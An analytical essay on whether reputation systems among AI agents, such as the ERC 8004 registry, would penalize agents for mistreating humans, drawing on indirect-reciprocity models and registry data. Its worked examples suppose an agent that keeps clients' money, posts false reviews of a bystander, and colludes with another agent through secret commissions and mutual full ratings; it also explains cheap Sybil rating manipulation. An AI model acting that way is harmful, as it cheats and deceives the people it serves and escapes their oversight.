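# Would AI agents' reputation systems penalize mistreating humans?

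## How reputation makes strangers cooperate

A reputation system lets people, firms or programs learn how a possible partner has treated others. Buyers on an auction site read a seller's ratings before they send money, and neighbours gossip about the builder who took a deposit and vanished. A cheat who will never meet the victim again still loses business, because third parties hear about the cheating and go elsewhere. But this protects victims only when others notice the mistreatment, pass on the news and disapprove. AI agents have begun to trade with one another, and they can use reputation, among other things, to choose partners. Would an agent's reputation fall when it mistreats a human, or only when it mistreats another agent?

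An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that acts and deals with others on its own or for someone. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, describe agents that sell services to people, buy data and computing time, hire other agents for part of a job and manage money for another party. A protocol called x402 has let software pay for online resources since May 2025, and Mastercard launched a service for transactions between agents in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). Two agents that meet this way may know nothing about each other. Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, a standard proposed in August 2025 for listing agents on a public blockchain, is intended to let them find and choose one another "without pre-existing trust". An agent's owner may be impossible to identify, let alone sue. Researchers at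 Google DeepMind, in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), foresee transactions too fast and too numerous for people to supervise directly. An agent then has to rely largely on the other agent's record of past conduct.

### The donation game

Theorists study the effect of such records with the donation game, which reduces a deal to one decision. Two players are drawn at random, one as the donor and the other as the recipient. The donor can give up an amount c to provide the recipient with a larger amount b. If the donor refuses, neither player gains or loses anything. The two players never meet again.

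Suppose four agents are called Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm, and each act of help takes c = 1 from the donor and gives b = 3 to the recipient. In the first round Ash helps Birch, which leaves Ash at −1 and Birch at 3. Birch then helps Cedar, and Cedar helps Elm. In the fourth round Elm can help Ash. If Elm helps, all four finish with 2. If Elm refuses, Elm keeps 3, Ash stays at −1, and the group's total is 6 instead of 8.

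Elm does better by refusing, whatever the others have done before. The same is true for Ash, Birch and Cedar when they are the donor. If all four agents consider only the current round's payoff, they will all refuse and finish with nothing, although each could have had 2.

Partners who meet often can solve this between themselves. Ash can wait for a turn as donor to Elm and refuse. This is direct reciprocity, and strangers cannot use it. In indirect reciprocity, third parties respond instead. Suppose Birch saw or heard about what Elm did, and is the donor to Elm in the fifth round. Birch refuses. Elm saved 1 in the fourth round but misses 3 in the fifth, without ever meeting Ash again. Birch is a discriminating donor, one who helps recipients with good reputations and refuses the others. Where enough donors follow this rule, even a purely selfish agent has a reason to help.

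Nowak and Sigmund (1998) simulated a population of 100 such players in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, a pair of papers on which much of the later modelling is based. Each player started with a score of 0, gained a point for each act of help and lost one for each refusal. A player's strategy was a threshold, and the player helped anyone whose score was at least that high. Each generation went through 125 random pairings, an average of 2.5 per player, and players then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. With b at 1 and c at 0.1, the population began with a random mixture of strategies, but after 166 generations every player had a threshold of 0, which meant helping anyone who had helped at least as often as they had refused.

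People behave much the same way when money is at stake. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005) reviews experiments in which players could pay to give a stranger a larger sum. Many players were more than twice as likely to give when they knew later partners would hear of it. Some gave even when nobody would hear of it, so reputation was not the only motive.

### Which refusals deserve blame

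So far a refusal has counted as bad, but it is less obvious that it should, since Birch refused too. An observer is anyone who sees or hears of an act and updates the donor's reputation. A social norm is the rule observers use to decide whether that reputation becomes good or bad. *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (Masuda, 2012) defines the three norms that matter most here. They differ only in the reputation a donor gets for helping or refusing a recipient whose own reputation is already bad.

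| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

Image scoring, the norm in Nowak and Sigmund's simulation, has a weakness, which the bottom row shows. Birch refused to help Elm because Elm had cheated Ash, but image scoring still gives Birch a bad reputation. Cedar, next in line to help Birch, refuses because of that reputation and gets a bad one too. Elm's one selfish act has set off a chain of refusals among agents who were all following the rule.

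A selfish agent therefore has little reason to discriminate, because punishing a cheat damages its own score, which it could protect by helping everybody. In a population of only discriminators and indiscriminate helpers, the two do equally well, so the helpers can multiply by chance until there are plenty for a new defector to exploit. When Nowak and Sigmund added mutation to their simulation, they got endless cycles of long cooperation interrupted by bursts of defection. Errors make matters worse, because an agent that meant to help and failed will start a chain just as Elm did. Panchanathan and Boyd showed in *A tale of two defectors* that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity when such errors occur, but a norm based on standing can.

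The solution is to judge the donor's act in light of the recipient's reputation. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls norms of this type second-order and notes that they can tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one. Birch isn't penalized for refusing to help Elm under simple standing or stern judging, but under stern judging Birch would get a bad reputation for helping.

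Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated 64 tribes of 64 members, each tribe with its own norm, and had the norms of defeated tribes shift towards those of the victors. Stern judging emerged across the range of benefits they tried, and image scoring performed considerably worse than the alternatives. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a model with a population of 100, in which b is five times c and everyone agrees on each member's reputation. Cooperation was about 0.51 under image scoring, 0.75 under simple standing and 0.96 under stern judging, on a scale where 1 means that donors always help.

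I would not want these figures to settle the ranking, though.

Norms that take the recipient's reputation into account depend on observers agreeing about it. When Pires and colleagues let each observer hold a private opinion, cooperation fell almost to zero under a norm close to stern judging but stayed moderate under one close to image scoring. Under stern judging, an observer who wrongly thinks a recipient is good will condemn a donor who rightly refused to help, which leads to further disagreements. Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so observers have fewer chances to make mistakes. People seem to expect to be judged by something like image scoring. In experiments that Nowak and Sigmund review, players who had justifiably refused to help a defector gave more in the next round, as if to repair their reputations.

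### How much observers have to know

Under any of these norms, a reputation is worth having only if later donors know about it. In their 1998 papers, Nowak and Sigmund worked out how often donors must know. Let q be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score, and suppose that donors who don't know it give the recipient the benefit of the doubt and help.

Suppose that nearly everyone is a discriminating donor, and consider an agent deciding whether to help a recipient in good repute. Helping costs c at once. The score that results lasts until the agent's next turn as donor, when a new act replaces it. If each round makes the agent donor or recipient with equal chance, and the game goes on for a long time, then on average one turn as recipient comes in between. In that turn an agent with a good score receives b for certain. An agent with a bad score receives b only from a donor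 who does not know the score, which has probability 1 − q, and so can expect (1 − q)b. The difference is qb. Helping therefore pays only if

qb > c, or equivalently q > c/b.

If b is 3 and c is 1, donors must know the score more than one time in three for a selfish agent to help. At q = 0.5, the agent gives up 1 to help and gains an average of 1.5 from a good score. At q = 0.25, it gains only 0.75, so it will refuse. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, with q in place of relatedness. Under Hamilton's rule, help between relatives can evolve if their relatedness exceeds c/b.

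The condition is necessary but does not guarantee cooperation. If the game may end soon, a donor has less time to collect the reward for helping. When another round follows only with probability w, the expected number of turns as recipient before the next turn as donor drops from 1 to w/(2 − w), and helping is worthwhile only if qbw/(2 − w) > c. Equivalently, the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). In the example, that threshold is 2 rounds if scores are always known, 5 if donors know them half the time, and 11 at q = 0.4. Enough donors must also use the scores. If only a share x of them do, the reward in a long game shrinks to xqb, so at q = 0.5 more than two thirds of donors must use scores.

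Reputation sustains cooperation less well in large populations, because a smaller fraction of potential future partners learns of each act. In one of Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, about ten players observed each interaction, and cooperative strategies made up on average 90 per cent of a population of 20, 47 per cent of a population of 50 and 18 per cent of a population of 100. The algebra also assumes that a bad score stays with whoever earned it. Gatta and colleagues study agents that can abandon an identity and return under a new one, and find that reputation restrains them less when switching is easier and quicker.

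### Recipients whose treatment nobody scores

For the derivation to hold, q must be the chance that a particular act changes how a later donor treats the agent that did it. This is narrower than how well the members of a community know one another, and it can be high for acts towards some recipients and zero for others.

A counted recipient is someone whose treatment changes the reputation of whoever dealt with them. If only agents are counted, observers ignore acts towards everyone else. With b at 3, c at 1 and q at 0.9 for acts towards agents, someone who helps an agent gives up 1 and gets back 2.7, while someone who helps anyone else gives up 1 and gets nothing back. Better records and more honest raters could raise q to 1 for agents, which would increase the return on helping them to 3, but the return on helping anyone else would stay at zero.

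In the donation game, the worst a donor can do is refuse to help, but the game can easily include exploitation if the donor may also take something worth 1 from the recipient. Taking from a counted recipient is a poor choice, because the taker gains 1 but loses its good score, whereas helping would have netted 1.7. With an uncounted recipient, taking yields 1, refusing yields 0 and helping yields −1, so an agent could take from uncounted recipients every time and keep a spotless reputation.

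Observers could also record every act and still fail to protect a class of recipients. They might treat every member of the class as having a bad reputation. Under simple standing, this has the same effect as ignoring them, because a donor ends up with a good reputation whether it helps or refuses. Stern judging is worse for them, because an agent that helped one of them would lose its own good reputation. Image scoring, though unstable, would protect them as long as observers applied it to everyone. Observers might instead apply a double standard, as Masuda's model of groups allows, and judge it bad to refuse an insider but good to refuse an outsider with an equally good reputation.

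Suppose that AI agents rate one another and use the ratings to choose partners. If one of them exploits a human and the others could learn of it, would they lower its rating, and by enough that it loses more than it gained from the exploitation? Or would they rate agents only on how they treat other agents?

Whether AI agents would cooperate with one another is a separate question from whether they would penalize mistreating humans. A community of agents could reach the stern-judging model's 0.96 cooperation figure whether or not its reputation system counted how agents treat humans. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks similarly argues that reciprocity could well emerge within a community of AIs and leave humans out. His reason is that AIs far more capable than people would gain little from helping them, much as people gain little from cooperating with ravens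 and rarely do.

This argument is strong for direct reciprocity but weaker for indirect reciprocity, where the recipient never repays anybody. Elm would have lost 3 even if Ash had been destitute, because Birch imposed the penalty. Likewise, a human with nothing to offer could be a recipient whose treatment counts toward an agent's reputation. Hendrycks's conclusion also requires assuming that agents with nothing to gain from humans would have no reason to care how other agents treat humans. The donation game can neither establish nor refute this assumption, because it takes the observers' norm as given.

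## Who is rated, whose treatment counts and who may complain

The rules of the software that stores ratings set part of the social norm before any observer forms an opinion. They determine who has a score, who can add to someone else's, and which entries count toward the score a later partner sees.

These rules determine who is a counted recipient, who is a rated party and who is a credible rater. A rated party has a score that others consult before dealing with it. A credible rater's reports change other parties' scores, which requires both permission to file reports and readers who give them weight.

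People often have only one of three roles: being rated, having their treatment affect someone else's rating, and being able to complain. An infant has no score and files no reports, but its treatment still counts because adults report it. A babysitter who neglects an infant will lose work once the parents tell the neighbours. A courier may have a score that every customer can see but no way to report a customer who lies about a missing parcel.

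None of the roles requires moral standing, which a being has if its interests matter for their own sake. Buyers avoid a supplier that cheated a shell company because they could be next, even if they don't care about the shell company. A buyer who believes that factory workers matter may still choose suppliers by a score that covers only price and delivery times. Similarly, AI agents could mark down an agent for cheating humans without caring about humans. They could also care about humans but rely on a score that leaves out how humans are treated.

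### One cheat and three victims

Suppose Elm, the agent that refused to help Ash, now sells travel bookings. Nadia pays Elm for a hotel room, and Elm keeps the money without booking anything. Nadia can post a rating, which other agents read. Elm also posts false reviews of Omar's guesthouse to steer travellers elsewhere. Omar has never dealt with Elm, and the rating system accepts reports only from clients, so he cannot report Elm there. Priya loses her money the same way Nadia did and posts the same complaint, but most agents use a formula that gives little weight to raters like her.

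Elm is rated throughout. How Nadia is treated counts, and her ratings are credible. Omar's ratings are not credible, and how he is treated counts only if someone else reports it. Priya formally has the same rights as Nadia, but in practice her position is much closer to Omar's.

The donation game gives a rough idea of how much closer. If b is still 3, c is still 1 and Elm again gains 1 by taking from a client, cheating immediately earns Elm 2 more than an honest booking. A good score is worth 3q, so Elm does better by being honest only if q exceeds two thirds.

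For a wronged client, q is the chance that somebody reports the act multiplied by the chance that the next partner heeds the report. If both chances are 0.9 for Nadia, q is 0.81 and Elm does better to book her room. If Priya is just as likely to complain but partners heed her only 30 per cent of the time, q is 0.27 and Elm does better to rob her. A simpler complaint form would not protect Priya, because q would rise only to 0.3 even if she complained every time. Omar's q is zero, though he would be the easiest of the three to protect. Elm loses nothing by leaving him alone, so a q of just over one third would be enough.

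### Who can file feedback under ERC 8004

ERC 8004, the Ethereum standard for listing agents, has had at least three different rules on who may complain. In the draft that Ethereum published in August 2025, every participant, including any human, had to register as an agent, and client agents gave feedback on the server agents that worked for them.

A later version from Ethereum, with an example dated September 2025, opened feedback to any client, "human or agent". But the agent first had to sign an authorization that named the client's address, an expiry time and a limit on the number of ratings. The drafters expected agents to sign when they accepted a task. The contract rejected any rating without a signature, so an agent that meant to cheat could block the client's rating by taking the job and never signing.

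The version that went live in January 2026 requires no such authorization. Anyone with an Ethereum wallet may rate any registered agent, except the agent's owner and the operators whom the owner has approved. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this rule in its account of the deployed contracts. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), a guide from a company that runs a search tool for the registry, gives the same rule.

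1. Find the number under which the agent is registered.
2. Send a transaction from a wallet, with the agent's number and a numerical value. The contract accepts almost any number, positive or negative.
3. Add one or two labels, such as "quality" or "safety", and if desired a link to a longer report, which can include proof of payment.
4. The contract checks that the sender is not the agent's owner or operator, and publishes the rating with the sender's address. It does not check whether the two ever dealt with each other.
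5. Whoever later wants to judge the agent chooses which raters and which labels to include, and averages those.

So Omar can complain. In this respect the registry is more open than an ordinary auction site, where only buyers and sellers can leave ratings. He would still need a wallet, and he would have to find out that the false reviews came from Elm and what Elm's registration number is. If Elm never registered, he can't rate it.

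He can also complain about anything, because raters invent their own labels. In practice, most ratings are about something other than how an agent treats people. Xiong and colleagues found that the most common labels on Ethereum concerned trust, quality, response time and whether the agent was online and reachable. A complaint under an unusual label may also be ignored. Quicknode's tool counts only ratings with an approved label and a value between 0 and 100 in its feedback score, so a rating labelled "defamed my guesthouse" could appear in Elm's public history without affecting the score.

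Only the wallet that filed a rating can withdraw it, which gives a cheat a reason to pay complainants to withdraw theirs. Quicknode's tool counts withdrawals against the agent's reliability, which makes this less attractive. Complaining also means giving up some privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* warns that anyone who indexes the public log can reconstruct who used which agent, how often and with what result. The warning concerns trading firms that want to hide their strategies, but a person who complains about a medical or legal agent would have at least as much to hide.

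### What the registry contains

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the registry's launch, in late January or early February 2026, until 13 May. They then looked for Sybil identities, which are multiple accounts that one party runs to fake independent opinions.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
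| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once flagged ratings are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Ratings without proof of payment or a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of filing one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

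To flag reviewers, the team traced each reviewer's wallet back to the account that first funded it, then to the account that first funded that one, and so on, and grouped reviewers who shared a common source. A shared source is evidence of coordination but not proof, because two strangers who got their first coins from the same exchange account would also share one. The percentages therefore depend on how well the method excludes such accounts. The behaviour of the largest groups also suggests coordination, since their members moved through long lists of agents and gave the same scores with the same labels.

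Even if the Sybil figures are wrong, the row on proof shows that almost no rating came with evidence that the rater had dealt with the agent. The team also checked payments directly on Base and found that only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever sent the type of transfer required for x402 payments in USDC, a digital dollar.

Ratings cost so little that an agent's owner can cancel out a cheated human's complaint. Suppose Nadia gives Elm its first rating, a 0 out of 100. Elm's owner can open new wallets and post nine ratings of 100, which lifts the average to 90. At the median prices in the table, this costs about 50 cents on Ethereum and less than 3 cents on Base. A liar can also ruin an honest agent's score, because the contract accepts huge negative numbers and takes a plain average. Xiong and colleagues calculate that one rating of about −155,000 would pull the most-rated agent, with 1,552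 ratings and an average of 99.9, down to zero. A partner who knows this has good reason to ignore the raw score, which means ignoring Nadia's true complaint too.

The share of feedback that comes from agents is harder to establish. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, mapped who rated whom on Ethereum up to 9 June 2026. Most feedback came from externally owned accounts, which are ordinary accounts controlled by a private key, and few were ratings of one agent by another. But software can also hold a private key, so an ordinary account may well belong to an agent. Commenters on the study added that agents may be evaluating one another off the blockchain, which the map doesn't cover.

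A few accounts can also file most of the ratings. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, counted 980 ratings of the first 10,000 agents, 645 of them filed by a single address. We cannot tell from records like these whether agents penalize the mistreatment of humans, because few ratings can be shown to come from agents, and even fewer can be shown to concern an actual interaction with anyone.

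### How the repairs would affect human complaints

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a settled payment or a confirmed task. They also recommend making influence more expensive, either by requiring a deposit that raters lose if their rating is successfully disputed or by weighting ratings based on how much money has changed hands. Wallets with a common funder should share a single cap on their influence, and a median or trimmed average should replace the plain average.

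These defences against fake reviewers are sensible, but several would hurt real victims. A rule requiring proof of payment would exclude Omar, who never paid Elm anything. Weighting reviews by payment would discount Priya's if she had bought one cheap room. If a consumer charity funded wallets for a hundred cheated travellers, the cap on common funders would count them as one reviewer. The median also hardly changes when an agent serves most clients honestly and robs a few.

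Quicknode's tool already gives less weight to feedback from wallets with little history, to stop floods of new accounts. Someone who books a hotel through an agent twice a year will probably have little wallet history compared with an agent that trades all day. Human reports could therefore lose most of their weight even if no agent has an opinion about humans.

An explicit double standard would be easy to add. Ethereum's September 2025 text called for agents to rate from their registered wallets to make their ratings easier to combine. Anyone who can identify agents' ratings can also exclude everyone else's. AI raters might also add their own biases.

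Xiong and colleagues also suggest a milder interim rule. The contract would record whether each rating has evidence behind it, and the summary would show how many ratings do and how many don't. Omar's complaint would then at least stay visible, and partners could decide how to interpret it.

Other proposals would add money or judges, and most are designed around the client. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract that holds a client's payment while an agent does a job. Only an evaluator may mark the job completed, so the client doesn't have to trust the agent's word. Under this contract, Nadia would have had a good chance of getting her money back. But it gives no role to someone like Omar, whom a job may harm even when the agent completes it perfectly.

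Developers have proposed other designs on Ethereum's discussion forum. In AgentBond, an agent deposits money before it accepts work. If it fails a client, the client receives the deposit as compensation, and two out of three reviewers can settle a dispute. In AgentChain, any watcher may challenge a result, but the dispute is over whether the agent ran a computation correctly, so false reviews that Elm wrote exactly as instructed would pass. One contributor wants each transaction by an agent to carry the signature of whoever authorized it, which would give Omar a person or company to pursue outside the rating system.

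The proposal closest to Omar's problem came from a contributor to the Ethereum thread, who argued that agents need a standard way to report failures, disputes and malicious behaviour, as ships have for collisions. A collision report does not depend on who hired the ship. Whoever writes the standard for agents would decide whether an incident report depends on who hired the agent, and that choice matters more to bystanders than anything in the formula for averaging scores.

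### Agents that hire people

In some markets the human does the work. RentAHuman, a site where AI agents could hire people for physical and online tasks, drew press attention in 2026. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited 779 task listings from 31 May 2026, nearly all from that site. Two coders read every listing independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

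Nearly half of the listings required workers to do something in the physical world, 37.1 per cent required a photo as proof and 30.9 per cent required proof of identity. Most of the requesters do not seem to have been agents, since 676 listings were labelled human and only 72 were labelled agent or bot. The agent-labelled listings were more likely to require physical action, proof of location or repeated checks (75.0 per cent against 55.3 per cent). That gap is weak evidence, because the 72 listings came from just 20 displayed names, the labels may be wrong, and YeckehZaare chose the comparison after seeing the data.

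Workers learn much less about the requester. The public fields that YeckehZaare describes include the price, the status of the listing, the number of applicants and the task itself. They do not include ratings by earlier workers or show whether the requester paid them. An agent could reject good work from five people in a row, and the sixth would see nothing unusual in the listing. YeckehZaare audited what listings asked for, not what happened afterwards, so the audit does not show how often this happens.

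Amazon Mechanical Turk, where requesters pay people for small online tasks, had the same imbalance years earlier. Requesters could screen workers by their record of approved work. They could also reject a finished task, pay nothing and keep the result, and Amazon gave workers no way to warn one another. Two researchers, Lilly Irani and Six Silberman, built a browser add-on called Turkopticon, which workers used to rate requesters on pay, fairness, speed of payment and communication. The add-on showed these ratings next to the tasks on Amazon's pages.

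In *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2020), Alan Benson, Aaron Sojourner and Akhmed Umyarov tested whether such ratings made a difference. In one experiment, they posted tasks as requesters with different reputations on Turkopticon. Those with good reputations attracted work of the same quality about twice as fast as those with bad ones. To test whether the ratings were informative, they had a worker who did not know them take jobs from both kinds of requester. The well-rated requesters paid about 40 per cent more an hour, because their tasks took less time and they rejected less of the work.

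Turkopticon made workers credible raters without Amazon's permission. Other workers acted on the ratings, so a dishonest requester lost labour even if no other requester disapproved. With a similar tool, workers on RentAHuman could punish agents that cheat people even if no other agent cared, as long as those agents needed human labour and could not easily return under a new name. The tool would not affect an agent like Elm, which sells to humans but does not hire them, unless the agents that deal with Elm chose to consult the ratings.

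### People represented by agents

Humans may not need any of the three roles if agents represent them. Suppose Nadia sends her own agent, Birch, to book the hotel room, and Elm cheats Birch. The record would list an agent as the victim. Other agents have a selfish reason to heed Birch's report, because Elm could cheat them next, and they need not know or care that the money was Nadia's. If most people dealt with agents through agents of their own, a system that counted only agents would still protect many humans.

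This protection works only where somebody notices the harm and reports it. A missing hotel room is hard to overlook, but Nadia will discover it at the reception desk and must then tell Birch. Overcharging is much easier to miss. In Project Deal, an experiment that Anthropic reported in 2026, AI agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. People represented by a stronger model got better deals, and those with a weaker one did not seem to notice that they had done worse. Nobody had cheated them, but people who cannot recognize a poor price cannot report a dishonest one either. If Nadia and Birch together catch one overcharge in three, q cannot exceed one third, which is below the two thirds required for honesty in the example above.

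The complaint also has to be recorded under the right name. A participant in the Ethereum thread describes companies whose agents pay through a regulated custodian, a firm that holds the money and the signing key. If the custodian signs the feedback as well as the payment, the registry records both under the custodian's key. If the company then changes custodian, the agent's record stays under the old custodian's key.

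Bystanders gain little from having their own agents. Even if Omar had an excellent agent, it would have taken no part in Elm's dealings, so it would have to search for the harm.

An agent can also mistreat the person it represents. Birch might accept a secret commission from Elm and book Nadia an overpriced room. Both agents would be satisfied and could give each other full marks. Whether Nadia could complain about Birch depends on who owns it. If she rents Birch from a company, she is a client and may file a rating. If she registered Birch herself, she is its owner, and the contract will reject a rating from her address under a rule meant to stop owners from praising their own agents. She could try again from a new wallet, but Xiong and colleagues recommend extending the ban to every wallet an owner has funded.

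## Reputation that stops at the edge of the group

Suppose the software lets agents read any complaint that Nadia, Omar or Priya posts about Elm. Elm's standing among agents then depends on how the other agents judge those complaints. They might penalize cheating an agent but not cheating a human. Humans could also lose out under a rule that treats everyone the same, if agents get their news mainly from agents and humans get theirs from humans. Theorists have modelled both cases, though with groups of people in mind.

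### A double standard

Masuda modelled a population of infinitely many groups, each infinitely large. In every round a random donor meets a random recipient, who belongs to the donor's own group with probability r and to another group otherwise. Only members of a player's own group know that player's personal reputation. Outsiders know only the group's reputation, a single score they apply to every member. Psychologists have found that people do tend to see outsiders as more alike than they are.

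Observers judge by three rules. When a donor deals with a member of their own group, the group uses the first rule to update the donor's personal reputation. When a donor deals with an outsider, the donor's group uses the second rule to update the donor's personal reputation, and the other groups use the third to update the reputation of the donor's whole group. Outsiders ignore what happens inside a group because they don't know the recipient's personal reputation, so they can't tell a justified refusal from a selfish one.

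The table gives one set of verdicts that Masuda found to be stable. Where it says "either", both verdicts lead to the same outcome.

| What the donor did | Donor's new personal reputation, in the donor's group | New reputation of the donor's group, among outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Helped a good insider | Good | No change |
| Refused a good insider | Bad | No change |
| Helped a bad insider | Either | No change |
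| Refused a bad insider | Good | No change |
| Helped an outsider | Either | Either |
| Refused an outsider | Good | Good |

Suppose AI agents are one of the groups, with b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.8. When Ash meets Birch, another agent with a good reputation, helping costs Ash 1 but preserves Ash's own good reputation. That reputation brings in 3 if the next donor Ash meets is also an agent, or 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on average, so Ash helps. When Ash meets Nadia, a human, helping also costs 1, but Ash will have a good reputation even after refusing her, so Ash refuses. Every other agent faces the same choices, so agents always help agents, never help humans, and all keep good reputations.

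Help inside the group is stable only if br > c, because a personal reputation is worth nothing when the next donor is an outsider. If r fell to 0.3, a good reputation would be worth 0.9, which is less than c, and Ash would refuse to help Birch too. A norm that exempts humans can sustain cooperation among agents only if they deal with one another often enough, in this example in more than a third of rounds. Agents that spent nearly all their time serving people would gain too little from a good reputation among agents.

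Condemnation from outside would not help Nadia. In some of Masuda's stable cases, the other groups condemn every refusal, so every group ends up with a bad reputation. Donors keep refusing outsiders, and their own groups approve because they consider it good to refuse a member of a bad group. The donors lose no help by refusing, since outsiders were already refusing them.

Masuda checked all 65,536 combinations of norm and behaviour possible in the model. In 270 of the stable combinations, insiders always help one another, and in 240 of those they never help outsiders. These counts don't measure how likely exclusion is, because Masuda did not model how norms arise or spread. Under different norms, cooperation across all groups is also stable and would give everyone a higher payoff.

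### The same rule with separate news

*Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2012) removes the double standard. In its model, observers apply the same rule to everybody, and donors help anyone they believe to be good, regardless of group. Each group has a single observer, whose verdicts all its members share. The observers don't share information with each other, and they occasionally record the wrong verdict.

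If an observer makes a mistake 2 per cent of the time and 80 per cent of meetings are within a group, Nakamura and Masuda's formulas give these results.

| | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| Insider's chance of being helped | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Outsider's chance of being helped | 0.955 | 0.50 |
| Gap between them | 0.025 | 0.48 |
| Share of all meetings in which the donor helps | 0.975 | 0.884 |

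Nobody in the model has anything against outsiders, yet under stern judging an outsider has only an even chance of help.

Suppose agents share one record and humans share another. The agents' record wrongly shows that Priya refused to pay for finished work, so Birch refuses to work for her. Agents approve of Birch's refusal, but humans know that Priya pays her bills, and they mark Birch down. Cedar sees nothing wrong with Birch in the agents' record and helps it. Humans who use simple standing don't object. Humans who use stern judging mark Cedar down too, for helping a bad agent, and will then mark down anyone who helps Cedar.

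Under stern judging, an observer approves of a donor who helps the good and refuses the bad. A donor follows its own group's opinion of the recipient, so its group approves of it, but an outside observer approves only if the two groups agree about the recipient. The groups therefore agree about the donor exactly when they agree about the recipient. Since the donor will be the recipient in some later round, their agreement or disagreement passes from player to player, and only an observer's mistake can change it.

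With an error rate of 0.02, exactly one of two observers makes a mistake in 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 4 per cent, of judgements. Each such mistake turns agreement into disagreement or the reverse. If two groups begin in complete agreement, they will agree about 96 per cent of players after everyone has been judged once more, 72 per cent after ten more judgements each and 51 per cent after fifty. In the long run, each group's opinion of the other's members is no better than chance. More accurate observers would slow this drift, but any error rate above zero eventually has the same result.

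Simple standing is more forgiving, because every observer approves of an act of help, whatever they think of the recipient. A donor gets an undeserved bad mark from outsiders in only two ways. The outside observer may make a mistake, which happens 2 per cent of the time. Or the donor may refuse someone whom the donor's group considers bad and the outside observer considers good. Let x be the chance that a group has a bad opinion of an outsider. In the 80 per cent of meetings within the donor's group, the donor has a bad opinion of the recipient 2 per cent of the time, and in the other 20 per cent the chance is x. Ignoring cases where two mistakes coincide,

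x = 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2x,

which gives x = 0.045. This is the 4.5 per cent of outsiders who miss out on help in the table. Better records do help here, since halving the error rate halves the gap.

Image scoring would treat insiders and outsiders alike, but in this model it gives everyone only a 50% chance of getting help and is not stable. A designer could choose stern judging for its success in single-group models and end up with the norm that treats outsiders worst. Nakamura and Masuda also tried mixtures of stern judging and simple standing, and favouritism increased steadily with the share of stern judgements.

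### Closed groups and stereotypes

Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, found almost the same gap in a model of two equally large "gossip groups" whose members meet insiders and outsiders equally often. Under stern judging, members considered 97 per cent of insiders good but only 47 per cent of outsiders. Under simple standing, the figures were 96 and 90 per cent.

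Their model also lets players move to whichever group earns more, so that the groups' norms compete. Stern judging usually won, even when it started in the smaller group, because its followers wasted less help on outsiders who would not return it. If agents used stern judging and humans used simple standing, then by the model's figures humans would consider 83 per cent of agents good, while agents would consider only 75 per cent of humans good. Agents would also receive help from humans more often than they gave it.

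Kessinger and colleagues also let players in the model differ in how willing they were to deal with outsiders. The less willing players earned more, because insiders were more likely to share their view of who deserved help, and the population became steadily more insular. The exception was when players earned more from dealing with outsiders than with insiders. Humans would benefit from this exception as long as AI agents earned more from dealing with them than with each other.

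Under stern judging, however, division into groups reduced the rate of cooperation from 0.93 with one group to 0.71 with two, and with enough groups cooperation collapsed. Agents that relied on several rival rating services would have good reason to merge the services' records, and if they wanted help from humans, they would have the same reason to keep a common record with humans.

Rival groups need not divide agents from humans. Oishi, Shimada and Ito (2012), in *Group Formation through Indirect Reciprocity*, began with a single population whose members held random private opinions of one another. Under stern judging, it always split into two camps that helped only their own members. If each player started with a 70 per cent chance of thinking well of any other, the camps ended up with 70 and 30 per cent of the population. None of the other 15 rules they examined produced rival camps. Bae,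 Shimada and Baek (2025), in *Indirect reciprocity as a dynamics for weak balance*, also use this type of norm to explain why social networks divide into factions. Since these camps form from early opinions rather than any trait of their members, an agent and its human clients could well end up in the same camp, opposed to other agents and their clients.

A shared public record may not be enough to stop groups from favouring their own members. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata et al., 2024) compared populations in which everyone shared one opinion of each player, each group shared its own opinion, or each observer held a private one. Favouritism appeared only when each group shared its own opinion. The ERC 8004 registry is public, but if agents count only agents' ratings and humans count only humans' ratings, it will work much like two separate,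 closed registries.

When agents know nothing about a particular human, they may fall back on their opinion of humans in general. Kawakatsu and colleagues modelled a crude form of this stereotyping, in which observers watch one random member of a group and give everyone in it the same reputation. In the model, stereotyping could increase cooperation if stereotypes were more widely shared than individual reputations. But it could also spread where it did harm, and was then hard to get rid of.

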